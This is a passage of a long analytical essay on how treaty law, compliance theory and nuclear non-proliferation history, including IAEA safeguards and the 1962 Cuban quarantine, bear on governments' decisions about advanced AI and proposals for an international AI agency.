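# How international law and international relations limit government decisions on advanced AI

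## How international rules reach government decisions

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. No legislature enacts it, no police force enforces it, and its main court can hear a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign ministries still employ large legal staffs to work out what it requires, and governments that break it usually claim to have complied.

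Governments now face at least six kinds of decision about advanced AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems and their expected successors. They permit or fund frontier projects, which try to build systems more capable than the best existing ones. They put AI into weapons. They allow or forbid exports of the chips that AI runs on. They may consider attacking a rival's project with malware or missiles. They use AI on their own populations, for example in policing and surveillance. They also decide whether to agree on a limit with other states and, later, whether to keep to it.

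Few treaties mention AI, so most of the law on these decisions is older and more general: the United Nations Charter's ban on force, the human rights treaties, the law of armed conflict, and the duty of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable care that activity under their control does not seriously harm other states. These rules are addressed to states, but companies build most of the systems. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the international lawyer Simon Chesterman observes that a few private firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, although states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. An international rule therefore tends to reach a company through a government, if at all.

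### Where the rules come from

To identify rules of international law, lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. It directs the judges to apply treaties, custom and the general principles of law that national legal systems share. The judges may use earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars only to help them find the rules.

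A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a document's title, such as "memorandum" or "declaration", does not determine whether it is a treaty. Article 34 adds that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so if forty states capped the size of AI training runs by treaty, a state that had not consented could still exceed the cap.

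Customary international law can close that gap, though slowly. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they accept the behaviour as law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the court's predecessor held that abstaining counts towards custom only when states abstain from a sense of duty. So if every nuclear power kept AI away from its launch decisions because the systems were unreliable, no custom would form, and states could abandon the practice once the systems improved without breaking a rule.

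A state can also exempt itself from a customary rule by openly opposing it while it is still forming and continuing to oppose it afterwards. Such a state is called a persistent objector. In 1951, the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always resisted it. The exemption is generally thought not to cover peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which the Vienna Convention allows no derogation. A major power whose lawyers follow emerging rules would have little trouble objecting to an ordinary AI rule in time.

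Soft law, which includes declarations, guidelines and most UN General Assembly resolutions, sets expectations without legally binding anyone. Political commitments, which are promises between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding, work in much the same way. Both are quick to make and can include states that would never join a treaty. They can also become binding if negotiators copy their wording into a treaty or states come to treat them as customary law. Until then, a government that ignores one owes other states only an explanation. Most international measures on AI take one of these forms. Chesterman calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding" and cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

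### Joining a treaty, and getting out of one

A government usually joins a treaty by signing the text and later ratifying it, which means formally accepting it as binding. Between signing and ratifying, it has a lighter duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signed a cap on training runs and then rushed through an enormous run before ratifying would probably breach this duty. The duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not become a party. In 2000 the United States signed the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, and in May 2002 it told the UN secretary-general in a short letter that it would not become a party.

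Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars them from citing domestic law to justify breaking it.

The rules on leaving a treaty matter more when the technology it covers changes monthly. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause that sets a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 presumes that a party may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, it must give twelve months' notice. The presumption has at least formal force. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which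 has no withdrawal clause, the secretary-general replied that it could not do so without the consent of every other party.

A state may also terminate or suspend a treaty in response to a "material" breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may do either. In a treaty with more parties, the others must agree unanimously to terminate it, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it only towards the violator. However, any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is one under which a party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a cap on AI development would almost certainly qualify, since one state exceeding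 it would change the position of all the others. This exception is fair to the innocent parties, but it means that one state's serious breach could lead all the others to lawfully suspend the cap.

Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can cite a fundamental change of circumstances, such as advances in AI, as grounds for leaving a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. The International Court of Justice has applied these conditions strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to justify ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on a system of dams by citing the collapse of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge. Parties to an AI treaty would find it even harder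 to argue that they had not foreseen rapid progress, because that progress would be the reason for the treaty.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has 119 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although the State Department accepts many of its provisions as customary international law.

### Whether a domestic court will enforce it

A treaty can bind a state under international law without being enforceable in that state's own courts. British judges will not apply a treaty until Parliament has passed a statute to give it effect, whereas Dutch judges can apply some treaty provisions directly, even when they conflict with a statute. The United States constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts enforce only those they consider "self-executing", meaning fit to operate without further legislation.

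In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts, even though it bound the United States internationally. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, although a 1963 treaty required them to. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over his case and others, and in 2004 the court ordered the United States to have its courts review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans. President George W. Bush directed the state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three because Congress had passed no law to implement the judgment, the underlying treaties were not self-executing, and the president could not turn them into domestic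 law by himself. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Under Article 27, these limits in domestic law did not excuse the United States from complying with the judgment.

An AI treaty would meet the same problem. If Congress passed no statute, an American judge asked to stop a company's training run might have nothing to apply. (A president who wants to leave a treaty meets fewer obstacles, since the constitution does not mention withdrawal and presidents have done it alone.)

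### Why states comply, when they do

The legal position does not explain why a government would keep a promise that has begun to harm its interests. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner give the most sceptical of the well-known answers in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that states pursue their interests given the power they have, and that what looks like obedience is mostly coinciding interests, coordination on a convenient rule, pressure from a stronger state, or cooperation between pairs of states that expect to deal with each other again. One of their historical cases is the custom that navies at war spare the enemy's coastal fishing boats. Navies had little to gain from seizing the boats, which Goldsmith and Posner think explains the custom better than a sense of obligation does.

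Andrew Guzman, in *How International Law Works* (2008), also starts from self-interest but finds more room for law. A state that breaks a rule risks reciprocal breaches, retaliation and a reputation for unreliability that makes its next agreement more expensive. A standard piece of game theory shows when such threats are enough. Suppose that two states each gain R per period while both comply, that a state gains T in the period when it cheats alone, and that both get P in every period after the agreement has collapsed. If δ is the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to this one, complying pays when

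δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If each state gets R = 3 when both comply, T = 5 when it alone cheats and P = 1 when both cheat, a state complies if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. If T rises to 20, it must value the next period at least about 89% as much. The formula assumes that others can punish cheating later, so it no longer applies if cheating yields a lead so large that nobody can retaliate. Some people in government believe that advanced AI offers such a lead, and that belief weakens the threat of retaliation even if it is wrong. Guzman expected law to matter least where the stakes are highest, as in matters of war and national survival.

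In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally tend to comply with the treaties they join, and that most failures come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to adjust. They therefore considered sanctions the wrong tool, and expected reporting, technical help and patient argument about what the text requires to bring most states back into compliance. This view is known as the managerial school.

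George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in a 1996 article, "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", that compliance is high partly because states sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They proposed measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more punishment is needed to keep states in compliance. High compliance with shallow treaties, achieved without sanctions, is therefore weak evidence of how well states would comply with a deep one.

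The managerial school has two replies. The first, which Chayes and Chayes stressed, is that what a state "would have done anyway" is not fixed, because negotiation changes what officials know and want. The second is that a promise that required no sacrifice when it was signed can start to bind later, when a new government or a new technology creates a temptation to break it. I find the second reply stronger, but it implies that years of compliance before the temptation arrives don't show that the treaty constrains anyone. A pledge to forgo an AI application that no military yet wants would have a perfect compliance record and very little depth. Statistical studies have tried to separate treaties that constrain states from treaties that only attract states already willing to comply, but scholars dispute the results.

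A 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink examines where states' preferences come from. It describes how norms, which are shared standards of what states ought to do, whether or not they are law, develop in stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have adopted the norm, including some whose participation is critical to its purpose, others quickly follow to gain legitimacy and esteem. In the last stage, officials stop thinking of the forbidden act as an option. The article uses the campaign against landmines as its example. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December. For frontier AI, the critical states are very few, and an agreement signed by a hundred others would achieve little without them. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, draws a similar lesson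 from nuclear energy, where good norms were necessary but needed states to enforce them.

In "Why Do Nations Obey International Law?" (1997), Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, described how international rules become part of a government's own laws and procedures. Officials, courts and campaigners argue over what a rule means until it ends up in statutes, military manuals and office routine. A government that wants to break the rule then has to override its own bureaucracy. This process works best where lawyers have access to the decision and some independence from the people making it, and neither is certain in a secret AI programme.

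### The Cuban "quarantine" of 1962

Abram Chayes was the State Department's legal adviser in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade, called it a quarantine, and kept it in place until 20 November.

Chayes explained in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a blockade was legally difficult because it is itself a use of force, against neutral ships as well as Soviet ones. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authorisation of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nobody had fired the missiles, and if placing them in Cuba was an armed attack, then so was placing American missiles in Turkey and Italy.

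So the State Department turned to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas. The Rio Treaty of 1947 allowed OAS members to approve armed force against a threat short of armed attack by a two-thirds vote. But Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional bodies from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's approval. Chayes's deputy, Leonard Meeker, argued that Article 53 did not apply because an OAS vote only recommended force and did not oblige members to use it.

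A government cannot ask twenty others for permission and then launch a surprise attack, so the advice to go to the OAS first was, in Chayes's words, "tantamount to saying" that there could be no air strike or invasion, at least at first. Going there took an extra day, while the missiles came closer to being operational and the press closer to the story. The law also shaped the operation. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman 2019), a study of the American and British archives, traces the word "quarantine" to a wish to avoid implying a state of war. The navy was to stop only military cargo, and to divert ships carrying it rather than seize or destroy them.

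Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October. The OAS met the next morning and approved it unanimously. Chayes took the resolution to the White House, where a secretary added it to the proclamation before Kennedy signed. According to Chayes, the navy had no authority to intercept ships until then.

Robert Bauer (2018), in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, doubts that law shaped this decision. Bauer, who had been Barack Obama's White House counsel, found from tapes and memoirs that Meeker received his assignment on 18 October, due that evening. By then the advisers had narrowed the choice to an air strike or a blockade, and Kennedy had made clear he did not want to declare war. Nobody asked Meeker whether the United States could lawfully use force at all. A year earlier, he had objected that the planned exile invasion at the Bay of Pigs clearly violated international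 law, and the secretary of state had asked him to stop raising the objection in memos to the president. Other lawyers in the room thought the OAS unnecessary. Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department held that self-defence was enough, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, held that law did not deal with "such questions of ultimate power".

The legal theory was also suspiciously flexible. In a memorandum of 11 September, before anyone had found the missiles, Chayes had written that an OAS-backed blockade could count as enforcement action under Article 53, which requires Security Council approval, and that the Soviet veto would make approval impossible. Six weeks later his office was arguing that the blockade was not enforcement action. Colman notes that some American officials doubted the theory, as did the British government's lawyers. Raymond Aron's sceptical essay *International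 Law*, from that December, began with Frederick the Great, who seized Silesia and left his jurists to justify it.

Chayes claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He called the decision "over-determined", since many considerations favoured the milder course, and said that the advisers who wanted a blockade stressed the law while those who wanted an air strike played it down. In his 1974 book he wrote that law had constrained the decision "substantively, but not decisively, and not directly". Bauer objects that this standard makes law's influence impossible to disprove, because any time officials spend on legal questions counts as evidence of it. His objection is fair against the general claim but weaker against the particulars, where the legal argument left evidence that can be checked: the day's delay, the vote before the signature, and the limited list of cargo.

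The reasons for those choices seem to fit Guzman's account better than Koh's. American officials avoided the self-defence argument partly because Moscow could have used the same argument against the American missiles in Turkey. Australian diplomats worried that if Soviet bases in Cuba counted as aggression, the Soviet Union might one day "quarantine" American weapons bound for Australia. Britain's prime minister asked Kennedy for the best legal case he could supply, because searching neutral ships in peacetime was hard to defend.

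Kennedy told congressional leaders on 22 October that if the OAS voted no, he would go ahead with an illegal blockade, though he also mentioned the possibility of declaring war. The OAS voted in favor, so he did not have to choose.

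## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors

In June 1946, sixteen years before the missile crisis, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons, at a time when no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's delegate, presented the offer to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs disposed of first and insisted on keeping its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year and never recovered.

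*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this episode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) stress that, because the bomb had shocked them, serious people between 1944 and 1951 discussed proposals that would normally have sounded naive. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

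States later settled for something narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that it stays civilian. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 made those inspections compulsory for nearly every country without nuclear weapons. Writers who want an international inspectorate for AI often start from the agency and the treaty, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023. The model appeals to them partly because inspectors already enter sovereign territory to check a technology with both civilian and military uses, under a treaty with 191 parties.

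### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its parties into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon state" is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a nuclear device since. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

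Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not make or acquire them. Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article III also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards.

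In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing party must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but does not need anyone's approval.

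Inspectors can measure whether a non-nuclear state has kept its side of this bargain, but Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline or numerical target. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, and thirty years later they have not done so. Article III's safeguards requirement does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states. They accept safeguards at selected facilities under voluntary agreements and can withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

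### How safeguards work

A state begins by declaring its nuclear facilities and giving the agency design information for each one. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one other location, according to the IAEA director general's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Originally, a state could wait to declare a new plant until 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the state to declare the plant as soon as it decides to build it.

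The state then keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a bank does of its cash. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors verify it and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = B + R − S − E

B is the opening stock, R is what the plant received or produced, S is what it shipped or used up, and E is the closing stock. The result is almost never exactly zero, because measurements have errors, and at a large plant the errors matter. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could be missing without exceeding the margin of error.

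How much that matters depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", after allowing for losses in manufacture (quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so the 80 kg would be ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that a skilled designer needs far less than either amount.

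| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines come from an estimate of how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built the secret workshops and tested everything except the nuclear core. Converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form would then take only seven to ten days. The one-month goal is therefore too slow to guarantee a warning before the material is ready, although a state considering diverting material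 must still expect inspectors to notice soon afterwards.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and on cameras that record activity around it. These preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, so if the seal is intact and the recording is complete, they do not have to measure everything again. During an inspection, they compare the plant's records with its stock, weigh and sample material, check the building against its declared design, and wipe surfaces for particles that could reveal undeclared work.

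If the director general finds a serious problem, he reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. If it finds that the state is, it reports the state to the Security Council under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. The agency can cut off technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but stronger measures require Security Council action, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto.

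Diplomacy can slow these last steps considerably. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025) reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. A year later, the Board was still offering to decide the "timing and content" of its formal report to the Council. It did so in a resolution that has the same title as the director general's report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

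### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and passed its inspections for years. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Iraq had also begun preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before the agency could react.

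The inspectors had done roughly what their mandate allowed, which was to check that declared material stayed where the state said it was. So in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires a state to also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples there. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but the NPT does not require one, so a state that is hiding nuclear work can decline.

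In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors detected the problem early. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994 until late 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it had to wait only the one day left on its old notice. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) calls the exit illegal for lack of proper notice, and some UN documents still describe North Korea's status as uncertain. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council adopted no resolution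 on it until July 2006, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October.

The nuclear facilities and expertise North Korea kept when it left the treaty matter more than the dispute over its notice of withdrawal. Article IV lets a state build up both while it is a member, and Article X lets it leave with them. The state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but enforcement depends on others being willing to act.

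Iran has stayed in the treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and by 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring it to declare new plants early. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote of June 2025, the United States joined the attacks, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

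By then, the IAEA estimated, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but it has made none since the attacks and cannot give the stock's size or location. It also does not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day the bombing began.

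Several attempts to restore inspections failed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then signed an agreement in September on how inspectors could return. Later that month UN sanctions returned under "snapback", a clause in the 2015 arrangements that kept them from being vetoed. When the Board passed a critical resolution in November, Iran cancelled the September agreement, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. New American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran said in November that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of further attack, though it affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. The agency maintains that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Murphy (2026) reported in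 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

Iranian members of parliament have proposed leaving the NPT since sanctions returned, but Iran had not done so by mid-November, when Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) still described withdrawal as a demand. Analysts in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) suggest that Iran can keep others unsure of its intentions by staying in the treaty without inspectors, whereas formal notice of withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb and give its enemies three months to strike. Article X, which requires that notice, may therefore be keeping Iran in the treaty, but through fear of attack rather than respect for the rule, and without the inspections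 that make its membership useful to everyone else.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty roughly every five years and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied, and the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

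This time the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The conference president never put the draft to a decision. A fallback text on improving the review process also failed, because Russia, China and Iran opposed it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

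Agreement on a final document would have changed little for the nuclear powers. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five quarrelled openly about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, which include criticism of the expansion of arsenals, a moratorium on producing fissile material and a reference to human control over nuclear weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, and warned the five not to assume that others would keep honouring their side regardless.

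### Whether membership changes what states do

The three failures are few compared with the number of members that have never tried to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. But the treaty may deserve little of the credit because, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued, states join agreements that require little of them. Sweden, for example, had largely abandoned its weapons research by the time it signed.

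Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from this self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's willingness to make treaty commitments from which of many other agreements it had joined, then compared NPT members with non-members that had been similarly inclined to join, allowing for influences such as security threats and economic capacity. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The difference in any one year is small in absolute terms, because in most years no state starts a weapons programme.

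That rarity also weakens such studies. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in 2009 that statistical work on proliferation depends on a handful of cases, and that scholars disagree about when several of the programmes began. The adjustment for selection is also imperfect. A government that readily joins treaties may still want the bomb, or a government may sign the NPT because it has just decided against the bomb, and researchers could not detect either motive from its record on other agreements.

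Other scholars give more credit to pressure from powerful states. Nicholas Miller (2014) found that since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) describe the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, which wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states and pressed their allies to join the treaty. South Korea fits this account well. It ratified the treaty in April 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, and gave the programme up after Washington put its alliance and its reactor purchases in doubt.

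These explanations are compatible with Fuhrmann and Lupu's result, since the treaty gave Washington a rule to cite and an agency to collect evidence. But they make the result harder to apply to AI, because the NPT worked best where the strongest states wanted to enforce it against weaker ones, and the countries closest to developing the most dangerous AI are themselves the strongest states.

### An "IAEA for AI"

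The critics Hatz reviews list the obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, software is easy to hide and quick to change, private firms lead the work, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Several add that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it does not fit, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and a warning against repeating the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. But if the analogy counts as useful whether or not it fits, its usefulness to scholars is no evidence that an AI agency would work, which has to be argued part by part.

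Advanced chips are usually treated as AI's equivalent of fissile material. They are physical, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes a great many. Baker (2023), one of the works in Hatz's review, argues that focusing inspections on chips could make the problem no harder than those nuclear verification has already handled. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, a documented chain of custody and built-in limits on how much training the hardware can perform. These measures correspond closely to declaration, accounting and seals in nuclear safeguards.

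The analogy between nuclear material and AI chips fails in three ways. First, chips emit no radiation, so an undeclared data centre is harder to detect than an undeclared stock of plutonium. Second, the significant quantity rests on physics, so 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it was in 1968. The computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed limit to go out of date, so they want an expert panel to revise it regularly. Each revision would reopen negotiations over the agreement. Third, a state diverts uranium by moving it or processing it further, but it could carry out a forbidden training run in a declared building without moving any chips. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which companies and armies regard as secret.

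Once training ends, the dangerous object is a file, and nobody can determine how many copies exist by weighing or counting. Nuclear inspectors who return after a gap can try to measure the nuclear material that is left, as the IAEA hopes to do in Iran.

Choosing the privileged states would be at least as hard. The NPT could define them as those that had set off a nuclear explosion before a certain date, because an explosion is public and unmistakable. AI has no equivalent event, and a line drawn in 2026 would freeze a ranking that changes every few months. The United States and China would presumably be among the privileged states, but the NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. If the main worry is what the leading states will build next, an AI treaty copied from the NPT would inspect the wrong countries. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only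 after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further, and they see no such shared understanding about AI yet.

Other countries would want something in return for agreeing to stay behind. "Chips for Peace" (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes giving them a share of AI's benefits, while members would regulate their own frontier developers and withhold chips from countries that stayed outside. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a similar "NPT+", though they acknowledge that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality. The offer could be worth more than access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, since most countries have more use for AI than for reactors. It would also be riskier to make, because a model that helps a government plan hospitals may also help its army. Suppliers could limit that risk by keeping the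 model at home and providing access over the internet. A recipient without its own chips could then lose access overnight, whereas a country with its own reactor and a stock of fuel could keep generating power after its supplier withdrew.

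## United States–Russia nuclear limits and how they ended

The NPT sets no numerical limit on the arsenals of its five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which own most of the world's warheads, accepted numerical limits in agreements with each other from 1972. The last of these agreements expired on 5 February 2026.

| Agreement | Main limit on each side | How it ended |
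|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences at two sites, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
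| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Expired in 2026 |

### The agreements of 1972

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding more than 200 intercontinental missiles a year, and both countries were developing interceptors to shoot such missiles down. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) covered both missiles and interceptors. Missile defences give an opposing state a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), so a limit on defences makes a limit on missiles easier to accept. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's interceptors to two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site with 100 launchers. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years, at about 1,054 land-based silos for the United States and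 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines.

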